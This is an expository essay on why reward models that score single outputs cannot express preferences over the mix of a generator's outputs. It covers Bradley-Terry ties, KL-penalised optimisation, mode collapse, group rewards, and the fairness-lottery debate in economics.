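# Preferences over sets of AI outputs where no single output is preferred

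## The software engineer example and how models learn from preferences

Companies that build generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, usually finish the training with human judgements. A person compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these picks to train the model to produce more of what people choose. This assumes that one output in each pair is better. For some prompts neither is better, but people still care about what the model produces over many attempts.

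A user who asks an image generator for a software engineer may get a picture of a woman or of a man. If both pictures are sharp and fit the prompt, the judge prefers neither, so the pair is a tie. But if the generator draws a hundred pictures for this prompt and all of them show men, someone may well judge them worse than a mixed hundred without objecting to any single picture. This is a set preference, a judgement that one set of outputs for a prompt is better than another. It need not follow from judgements of individual outputs. Here it concerns the mix, meaning the shares of women and men among the model's outputs.

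The same problem arises with prompts that have nothing to do with gender. When someone asks a language model for a random digit from 0 to 9, 3 is as good an answer as 5. But a model that answers 7 every time has failed, even though each 7 is a good answer on its own. This prompt determines the target mix, meaning the shares that someone wants the outputs to have, which is one tenth for each digit. The software engineer prompt doesn't determine a target, so a person who wants half women and half men, or the share of women in the profession, has to argue for it.

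The software engineer example and the choice between 3 and 5 come from *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) had made the point in June 2024 with the prompt "doctor". A single picture may show a man or a woman, but a generator that draws mostly men over repeated samples has a bias, which Li and colleagues locate at the level of the population of outputs. Wang and colleagues report that they learned of this work only while finishing their own manuscript. Both teams trained models on comparisons between groups of outputs.

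Neither group claims that every prompt works this way. Li and colleagues avoid prompts such as "the president of the United States in the 1800s", for which a picture of a woman could count as a factual error. When a prompt has one right answer, it is good for a model to give that answer every time. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

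### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of video games and simulated robots, and fitted a reward function to their choices. Language model developers later adopted the method, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a model to imitate chosen examples, and use the result as the base model. They sample pairs of outputs from it, ask people to pick one from each pair, and fit a reward model, a second network that scores each output individually. Then they train the base model to produce outputs that score highly.

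The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two outputs, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an output. The probability that a person picks $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

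where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. With $y_w$ for the output that the person picked and $y_l$ for the other one, they minimise

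$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Each score depends on the prompt and one output, not on the model's other outputs, so it is a single-output reward.

In the last phase the developers train the generator, written $\pi$, to maximise

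$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected score. The second is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the outputs of $\pi$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models have the same distribution and grows as their distributions move apart. If a base model gave all ten digits with equal probability, the penalty for a model that always answered 7 would be $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it has learned from, and without the penalty the generator may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty is the only term in the objective that depends on the whole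 distribution of outputs other than through an average of single scores, and it compares that distribution with the base model's, not with a target mix.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

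where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs of a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss that contains only the generator and the base model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

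Each training step raises the probability of the picked output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished picture from such a model, because that would mean summing over every path from noise to picture. The variant Diffusion-DPO therefore uses a bound that developers can evaluate step by step.

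Much of the research on images draws its comparisons from *Pick-a-Pic*, a public collection that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built by logging the choices of people who used their web application. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses the second version, which has 851,293 pairs of single images over 58,960 prompts.

### What a tie is not

In the Bradley-Terry formula one of the two outputs always wins, so a tie has probability zero. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes several fixes. The simplest counts a tie as half a win for each side. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension, a judge reports a preference only when the perceived gap exceeds a threshold, so ties become more frequent as the scores get closer. Kirstain and colleagues let their users declare a tie and trained their reward model, PickScore, to predict a 50:50 split for such pairs. The loss on a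 tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a score for single images can record that the woman and the man are equally good answers.

However, a 50:50 split in the data does not prove that anyone sees a tie. If half of the raters firmly prefer the picture of the woman and the other half firmly prefer the man, their pooled picks look the same as those of people who have no preference. The remedy is to fit a separate score for each person, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs. A personal score helps a user who likes one kind of picture better, but not one who likes both equally and wants to see both.

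A preference may also exist but be too weak to show. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that judges report ties either when the objects are equal in quality or when the judges can't perceive the difference. More data can separate the two cases, but if people pick one output 51% of the time, it takes about 9,600 comparisons to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. Finer questions also help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of text answers, raters who compared two answers with the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Any two actual pictures of software engineers would probably give a similar result, since they differ in lighting, pose and background. The claim in the example is only that perceived gender, the category that a viewer or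 classifier assigns to the depicted person, gives no reason to prefer either picture.

Incomparability is harder to distinguish from a tie. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows a judge four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Options are incomparable when objectives conflict, as when one self-driving car is faster and the other is safer. Under these definitions, a small improvement to one option distinguishes the two conditions. If two pictures are tied, sharpening one slightly makes it the better one. If the faster car becomes slightly faster and safer but remains less safe than its rival, the judge still cannot rank them. Some people may consider even the software engineer pair incomparable, if they value both a typical picture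 and one that departs from the stereotype. They can hold the same set preference, but equal scores would misdescribe their view of the pair.

Christiano and colleagues already let their raters answer "equally good" or "unable to compare" instead of picking one option. They recorded "equally good" as an even split between the two options and left comparisons marked "unable to compare" out of the database.

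### What a forced choice records

Many interfaces offer neither. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts two rating scales. One has five points, with "tie" in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude, has eight points and no middle, so raters must favor one output. A rater who sees two equally good pictures on such a scale still has to choose between them, and must do so on some basis other than their merit.

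When options are equally good, their position often affects which one is chosen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and they explained the choice by differences that did not exist. In a study of image quality with 342 observers, *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) traced a group of raters who always clicked left to an interface that had the left button as its default. AI judges have similar position biases. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen chose the first-shown image in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread.

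Asking raters for their reasons would not identify these picks. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and many defended the swapped answer on its merits.

If the software shuffles the positions, women and men appear in the favoured position equally often, so a habit of favouring one position adds only noise to the comparison between them. Shuffling does not remove a habit of favouring certain content. Suppose that raters who must choose pick the man in 55 of 100 tied pairs because he looks more like the engineers they have seen in films. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of $\ln(55/45)$, about 0.2, and nothing in the data distinguishes that gap from a small difference in quality.

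Training on purely random labels can still bias a reward model. Wu also trained reward models for text on real comparisons after swapping a growing share of the labels at random. When 50% are swapped, the labels carry no information about which answer people preferred, but the models' scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Because this experiment used text, image reward models would have to be tested directly to learn which features they would fall back on and whether perceived gender is among them.

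One option is to discard the doubtful pairs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people who have no real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who calls the woman and the man equally good may hold that opinion firmly and repeat it a month later, in which case the tie is accurate information. Current practice can still discard it. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair that they sent out for annotation, and trained their image reward model only on pairs with an agreement level above 95%. This filter removes pairs on which raters split evenly, which are the evidence that would keep the two scores close. Offering raters a tie option seems better, and it may also improve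 agreement. When Kirstain and colleagues piloted their application, raters agreed more when shown two images with a tie option than when shown two images without one.

### Six women among a hundred doctors

Li and colleagues counted the women in images generated from prompts that didn't specify a gender. They found 6 among 100 images for "doctor" and none among 100 for "engineer". They don't name the generator in that passage, but the base model in the paper's image experiments is SDXL, an openly available text-to-image model, and the paper's opening illustration shows SDXL producing mostly male doctors. These counts measure only perceived gender, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a person in a generated image has no actual gender identity. With only 100 images per prompt, the generator's true share of women could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for doctors and up to 3% or 4% for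 engineers, still far below half in both cases.

Comparisons between single pictures from this generator would rarely involve a difference in gender. If women appear in 6% of its pictures of doctors, two random pictures both show men in 88% of pairs and show one man and one woman in only 11%. For "engineer", a rater would compare men with men almost every time. When a mixed pair does come up and the two pictures are equally good, the accurate answer is a tie.

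## Why a score for single outputs cannot express a preference for a mix

A reward model that scores the picture of the woman and the picture of the man equally is correct that neither is preferred. But if a set's score is the average of its pictures' scores, a mixed set then scores the same as a uniform one. If the two pictures have different scores, the mixed set's average falls between those of the two uniform sets, so it cannot rank above both. This is true for a pair of pictures and for everything that a model would produce for a prompt.

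### Adding up the scores of a set

Suppose that the score of a set is the sum of its members' scores. Write $r_W$ for the score of a picture of a woman and $r_M$ for the score of a picture of a man, with the two pictures otherwise equally good. Two women score $2r_W$, two men score $2r_M$, and a woman and a man score

$$r_W + r_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2r_W + 2r_M),$$

which is the average of the two uniform pairs. An average never exceeds the larger of its two numbers, so the mixed pair cannot beat both uniform pairs. If the pictures tie, all three pairs score the same. If the woman's picture scores higher, two women win. Someone who ranks the mixed pair above both uniform pairs has a preference that no choice of $r_W$ and $r_M$ reproduces.

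The same is true of larger sets. With $j$ women among $k$ pictures, the sum is $k r_M + j(r_W - r_M)$, which is linear in $j$, so it is either constant or highest at $j = 0$ or $j = k$. Taking the average only divides the sum by $k$. Scoring a set by its best member doesn't help either, because the mixed pair then ties with the better uniform pair. When all the pictures have the same score, no rule that uses only their scores can distinguish between sets of $k$ pictures, because every set has the same $k$ scores. A mixed set may still win because its pictures happen to be sharper, but a uniform set of equally sharp pictures would do just as well.

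To express a preference for a mix, the score of a set must use information about its members that a single overall score leaves out. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) give each image a separate score for each category, take the highest score in the set for each category, and then add those highest scores together. They point out that the order matters. If each image's category scores sum to one, adding them within each image first gives every image the same total, so a mixed set and a uniform set score the same.

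Asking people to compare groups is therefore not enough if the score fitted to their answers is still a sum. Wang and colleagues define a reward for a whole group, but their training loss averages $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the score implicit in DPO, over the outputs in the group. Suppose 50% of the pictures in the preferred groups show women, compared with 6% in the rejected groups. The two averages then differ by $0.44\,(s_W - s_M)$, where $s_W$ and $s_M$ are the implicit scores of pictures of women and men. The loss keeps falling as $s_W$ rises above $s_M$, even after the model has passed an even mix. In their random-number experiment, they also add a log-likelihood term to stabilise training. If a developer computes such a term on the preferred groups, it pulls the model towards the mix in those groups, which gives training a stopping point that the averaged scores do not provide.

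### Averaging over everything a model produces

Developers train a generator on its expected score, not on the score of one set. If the generator draws a woman with probability $p$, that expectation is

$$p\,r_W + (1-p)\,r_M = r_M + p\,(r_W - r_M).$$

The expected score is linear in $p$. If the two scores are equal, the slope is zero, and a generator that draws women 6% of the time gets the same expected score as one that draws them 50% of the time or never. If the scores differ, the expected score is highest at 0% or 100% women. Likewise, if all ten digits are equally good answers to a request for a random digit, a model that always answers 7 gets the same expected score as one that gives each digit a tenth of the time.

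Now take a group reward that draws two pictures and pays 1 if one shows a woman and the other a man, and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is

$$2p(1-p).$$

This is 0.11 at $p$ = 6% and reaches its only maximum, 0.5, at $p$ = 50%. (The figures for the doctor example, here and later, are calculated from Li and colleagues' count of 6 women in 100 images; no paper reports them.) Onoda and colleagues prove a general version for sets of $k$ draws, in which the expectation is constant when $k = 1$ and, for larger $k$, has its only maximum at equal shares.

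The group reward works because the value of a picture depends on what else the model draws. When 6% of pictures show women, a picture of a woman differs from the other draw 94% of the time and a picture of a man only 6% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.94 and 0.06. At 50% women, both average 0.5. At 70%, a picture of a woman averages 0.3 and a picture of a man 0.7. No fixed pair of scores can favour women at 6%, men at 70% and neither at 50%.

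This kind of reward doesn't have to favor equal shares. If a developer assigns a reward of 1 to a mixed pair, 0 to two men and −2 to two women, the expected reward is $2p - 4p^2$, which peaks at 25% women. The developer has to choose these values, and in doing so chooses a target mix.

### What the KL penalty does to the mix

Actual training also includes the KL penalty, which is not linear in the shares. To see why the penalised objective has the solution $\pi^*$ on which DPO relies, write the score as $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and put both terms under one average:

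$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is smallest only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one and only optimum.

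GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take this as their starting point. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few of the good answers. Since training with the penalty amounts to matching $\pi^*$, they ask whether $\pi^*$ is diverse in the first place. Dividing the probabilities of two outputs removes $Z$, and for women and men this gives

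$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(r_W - r_M)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's share of women and $p^*$ is the share at the optimum.

With a true tie, the exponential equals one, so a 6% share of women stays at 6%. This holds for every value of $\beta$, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to change the mix will not move the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same is true when the penalty uses the forward divergence, which swaps the two distributions and is reputed to preserve variety. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training on problems with checkable answers neglects correct answers that the base model seldom gives, because the update multiplies the base model's probabilities.

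Small errors in the scores can distort the mix more than a tie does. Suppose that the reward model scores men 0.1 higher for no good reason and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a woman then fall by a factor of $e$, which cuts the share of women from 6% to about 2.3%. With a balanced base model, the same gap cuts the share from 50% to 27%. If developers use the trained model as the base for another round with the same reward model, 2.3% becomes about 0.9%. The gap of 0.2 from the earlier example of forced choices would reduce 6% to about 0.9% in a single round at the same $\beta$.

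The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the gap to $\beta$. At $\beta$ = 1, the forced-choice gap would only reduce 6% to 5%. But GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that value, a gap of 0.1 between two outputs with equal probability under the base model makes the higher-scoring one more than $10^{43}$ times as probable.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite result, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every output the base model can produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in $10^{43}$, which is so low that no user would ever see the output.

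If developers drop the penalty, any gap in score makes it optimal to produce only the higher-scoring category. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as a model that puts all its probability on the single best-liked output. If the scores tie exactly without the penalty, every mix is optimal, including whichever one training happens to end on.

With the group reward for mixed pairs and the same penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1, base share 6%), $2p(1-p)$ minus the penalty is highest at about 44% women. The penalty still pulls towards the base model, but this reward pulls towards an even mix.

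### A single-output reward that hits the target

However, a developer who knows the target mix can reach it exactly with a single-output reward. Let $t(y)$ be the probability that the target gives to output $y$, and set

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The base probability then cancels in the formula for the optimum, leaving $\pi^* = t$. DPO uses this step in reverse, and Hu and colleagues note that it holds for any reward. So every target mix is the optimum of some single-output reward, as long as the base model produces each wanted category at least occasionally.

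For the doctor prompt with $\beta$ = 0.1, a target of 50% requires a score of 0.212 for women and −0.063 for men, a gap of 0.275. The odds rise from 6:94 to 1:1, and the model draws half women. This reply succeeds and limits what the linearity argument proves. A single-output reward cannot by itself rank an even mix above all others, but it can make the even mix the optimum when combined with a curved penalty. Each increase in the share of women adds the same amount of reward per percentage point, while the added penalty grows as the model moves further from its base. The developer chose the score so that the two balance at 50%.

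The bonus of 0.275 produces an even split only when the base model draws 6% women. For a prompt where the base model already draws 70% women, the same bonus again multiplies the odds by 94/6, which raises the share to 97%.

| Base model's share of women | Share after a bonus of 0.275 at $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 33% |
| 6% | 50% |
| 12% | 68% |
| 70% | 97% |

The first three rows matter even for a single prompt, because the sample of 100 doctors leaves the true share of women uncertain, between about 3% and 12%. A developer who computes the bonus from this sample may end up with one third women or two thirds. For "engineer", the sample contained no women, so the estimated base share is zero and the formula gives an infinite bonus.

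The score also has to change with $\beta$. If the developer keeps the bonus of 0.275 but halves $\beta$ to 0.05, the optimum is 94% women, which reverses the base model's proportions. If $\beta$ doubles to 0.2, the optimum is 20% women. GX-Chen and colleagues show the same sensitivity in a simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with a reward of 0.75 but a higher base probability. They calculate that the two regions should be equally likely at a $\beta$ of 0.132, and in their runs the more likely region switches between 0.15 and 0.10.

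A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle give a different bonus for each profession. But it could not learn these bonuses from comparisons of single pictures. If raters find two pictures equally good, the learned gap between their scores is zero, while a bonus of 0.275 would mean that raters pick the woman 57% of the time. For a prompt where the base model draws mostly women, the bonus would have to mean that the same raters favour men. The bonuses are calculated from a target that someone has chosen and a count of the base model's outputs, so they no longer measure which of two pictures is better.

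Hu and colleagues show a related problem with DPO and a broad family of similar losses, which apply the same restraint to all prompts. Suppose the base model already matches the ideal distribution for some prompts but not others, such as a generator with a good mix for "teacher" and a poor one for "doctor". Under mild assumptions, they prove that if minimising one of these losses brings the model closer to the ideal on the second group, it must move the model away from the ideal on the first.

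#### Two ways of using the idea

GX-Chen and colleagues turn the log-ratio into a training method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the anchor is the output that the base model finds most probable among those whose reward exceeds a threshold. Every other output above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own under the base model. The optimum then gives all outputs above the threshold equal probability. The method recomputes the bonus for each prompt and needs no target other than equal probability.

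In one test of MARA, a small chat model was trained on user conversations with a learned reward. On a count of functionally distinct answers, the better of two MARA versions scored 4.62, compared with 4.01 for the base model and 3.96 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. But on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, MARA and GRPO both scored 0.193, below the base model's 0.220. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual outputs rather than categories. If the good pictures include many more distinct pictures of men than of women, giving each picture equal probability would still produce mostly men. MARA also uses the base model's probability of each finished output, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model, so an image developer would have to use estimated category shares instead.

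In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) question whether developers should maximise the score at all. They assume that a rater has an implicit distribution over outputs and, when comparing two, picks each with a chance proportional to its probability under that distribution. This is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, and they prove that the best-fitting reward $r$ is the logarithm of the rater's distribution, up to a constant. A developer could then sample outputs in proportion to $e^{r}$ instead of searching for the highest $r$. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons drawn from a distribution with two peaks, their reward model recovered both peaks.

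Under this reading, tied outputs receive equal probability regardless of the base model. This suits random digits, and it keeps small rater errors small. If raters pick the man in 55% of tied pairs, 55% of the outputs show men, not 99%. It works less well for prompts with a right answer. If raters choose the correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time, the model would give the wrong one in 5% of its outputs. Sampling from the scores also forces an equal mix of tied outputs, so a person who sees no difference between the two pictures but wants the generator to match the profession's actual share of women cannot express that through pairwise picks.

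### Tasks that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines more generally which goals a reward can represent in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states and earns a Markov reward for each step, meaning a reward that depends on the current state and action but not on the history. A designer specifies the task as a set of acceptable policies (rules that fix an action for each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can capture.

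One of their examples has almost the same structure as the pair of pictures. An agent faces two states with two actions in each, and must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, one taking the first action and then the second, and the other doing the reverse. Any Markov reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to repeat the same action. If the states are two draws from a generator and the actions are "draw a woman" and "draw a man", the acceptable policies are the two orders of a mixed pair. Because the rewards for the two steps add up, the two mixed orders have the same combined reward as the two uniform sequences, so they cannot both earn more than both uniform sequences. A designer could reward a woman in the first draw and a man in the second, but that would express a preference for only one order.

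A second example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, so its moves can be wrong only in combination. To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. In nearly all settings, some tasks were impossible to express, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

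They also prove that, for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward works in all of them. The log-ratio bonus has a similar defect, since a suitable bonus exists for any given base share, but no single bonus works for every base share.

These theorems are only an analogy to the software engineer case and don't prove anything about it, because they cover deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, while a mix involves probabilities. Some of the counterexamples are also less interesting than others, such as one discussed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) in which the two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward could distinguish them. Using several scores can help where one fails. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any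 set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several dimensions that characterises it.

In standard reinforcement learning, the objective is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state, so it is linear in those frequencies. In convex reinforcement learning, the objective can be a curved function of the frequencies. Typical goals are to visit all states evenly or to match a demonstrator's frequencies, and a target mix of women and men is the same type of goal. The group reward $2p(1-p)$ is also a curved objective of this kind, as is the ordinary KL-penalised objective, whose curvature comes entirely from the penalty.

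A common way to solve such problems is to use the slope of the objective at the current frequencies as a temporary reward. For $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of women, the slope is $2 - 4p$. The reward for women is therefore 1.76 points higher than for men at 6% women, equal at 50%, and 0.8 points lower at 70%. Each of these is an ordinary single-output reward for one small training step. But a developer who froze the first one and trained on it without a penalty would end up with only women, so the reward has to be updated as the model changes.

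### Why training collapses even when answers tie

In the closed-form optimum, answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. A base model that strongly favoured 1 could explain the runs that ended on 1, but not those that ended on 2. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers in nearly equal shares.

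The optimum alone does not account for this result, so the path that training takes must matter too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for a simple model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and climbs the gradient of its expected reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes according to

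$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so of two equally good outcomes the more frequent one grows faster.

Sinha and colleagues say that this happens even when rewards are equal. By their equation, however, every update is zero if all outcomes tie, because no outcome beats the average. Tied outcomes get different updates only if the model also produces something worse. Suppose that half of a generator's pictures of doctors are botched and score 0, while the other half score 1, with good pictures of men making up 47% of the total and good pictures of women 3%. The average score is 0.5, so the update for men is 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.235 and the update for women is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. As the model learns to avoid botched pictures, it also shifts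 from women to men, although good pictures of either score the same. In the experiment with 1 and 2, badly formatted answers could have had the same effect.

This doesn't always make collapse inevitable. A KL penalty changes the objective so that, at the optimum, outcomes with equal reward occur in the same ratio as in the base model. But a weak penalty may take a very long time to undo early drift caused by the reward, and training usually stops well before then.

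Another proposed explanation is the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites the textbook result that minimising a reverse KL divergence makes a model concentrate on one peak of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds for restricted models, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A model that can represent both peaks will match both, and they think large neural networks are flexible enough to do so. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls between the two positions. If the network cannot represent the ideal distribution over all valid answers, a small $\beta$ pushes it towards the valid distributions it can represent, which may put nearly all their probability on a single answer. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. It seems more plausible for the enormous set of valid proofs or programs than for a mix of women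 and men, since a generator that already draws both can probably draw them in other proportions.

Sinha and colleagues propose to remove the multiplier by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The shares then settle in proportion to the rewards, so two tied categories end up at 50% each. In practice, they estimate the probability from a group of samples. If 6 of 100 pictures show a woman and the rest show a man, the reward for each picture of a woman would be divided by 0.06 and the reward for each picture of a man by 0.94. This is a group reward, because each picture's reward now depends on the others in the group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

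The correction requires rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Scores of 1.1 and 1.2 give shares of 48% and 52%. Subtracting 1 from both scores leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, but the shares become 33% and 67%.

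## Preferences over sets in economics and computer science

Economists met a similar problem in the 1960s, in a debate about how to share out goods. John Harsanyi had argued for utilitarianism, the view that a policy is as good as the total welfare it produces, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He reasoned that a planner who chooses rationally under risk, and respects the preferences of people who do the same, must rank policies by a weighted sum of those people's utilities. Peter Diamond replied in a comment with almost the same title, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), which gave a counterexample with two people and one good.

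### A coin toss between equal claims

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of a donated kidney. Two patients need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other. Yet many people think the planner should toss a coin, because then the patient who goes without has at least had a fair chance.

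Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, values an uncertain option at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One of its assumptions is the independence axiom. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) states this axiom for coin tosses. If outcome X is at least as good as Y, a toss that gives Z on heads and X on tails is at least as good as one that gives Z on heads and Y on tails. The comparison between X and Y on tails must not depend on what would have happened on heads.

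Write A for "person 1 gets the kidney" and B for "person 2 gets the kidney". The conflict then takes four steps:

1. A and B are equally good.
2. A toss that gives A on heads and A on tails is the same as A for certain.
3. Replace A on tails with B. Because A and B are equally good, independence requires the new toss to be exactly as good as A for certain.
4. The new toss is the fair lottery, which Diamond ranks above A for certain.

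When A and B have the same utility, changing the odds of the toss between them doesn't change its expected utility. Similarly, when a generator's pictures all have the same reward, changing how often it produces each one doesn't change the expected reward.

The conflict can also arise when someone prefers one outcome to the other. Fudenberg and Levine describe a person who would rather get 8 while another person gets 5 than have both get 7. That preference reverses when the choice applies only if a coin lands tails, and heads gives this person 1,000 and the other person nothing. Independence forbids the reversal because the heads outcome is the same under either choice. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading economic models of fairness cannot produce this reversal if economists use expected utility to extend them to lotteries.

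*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives a family version of the example. A mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. If the coin favours her daughter, it seems that the mother should toss again, and then again after that, because she prefers a toss to simply giving her daughter the treat. Machina answers that the son has already had his chance. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), he thinks the charge of inconsistency assumes that only future possibilities may count, which is independence applied over time. Using the charge to defend independence is therefore circular.

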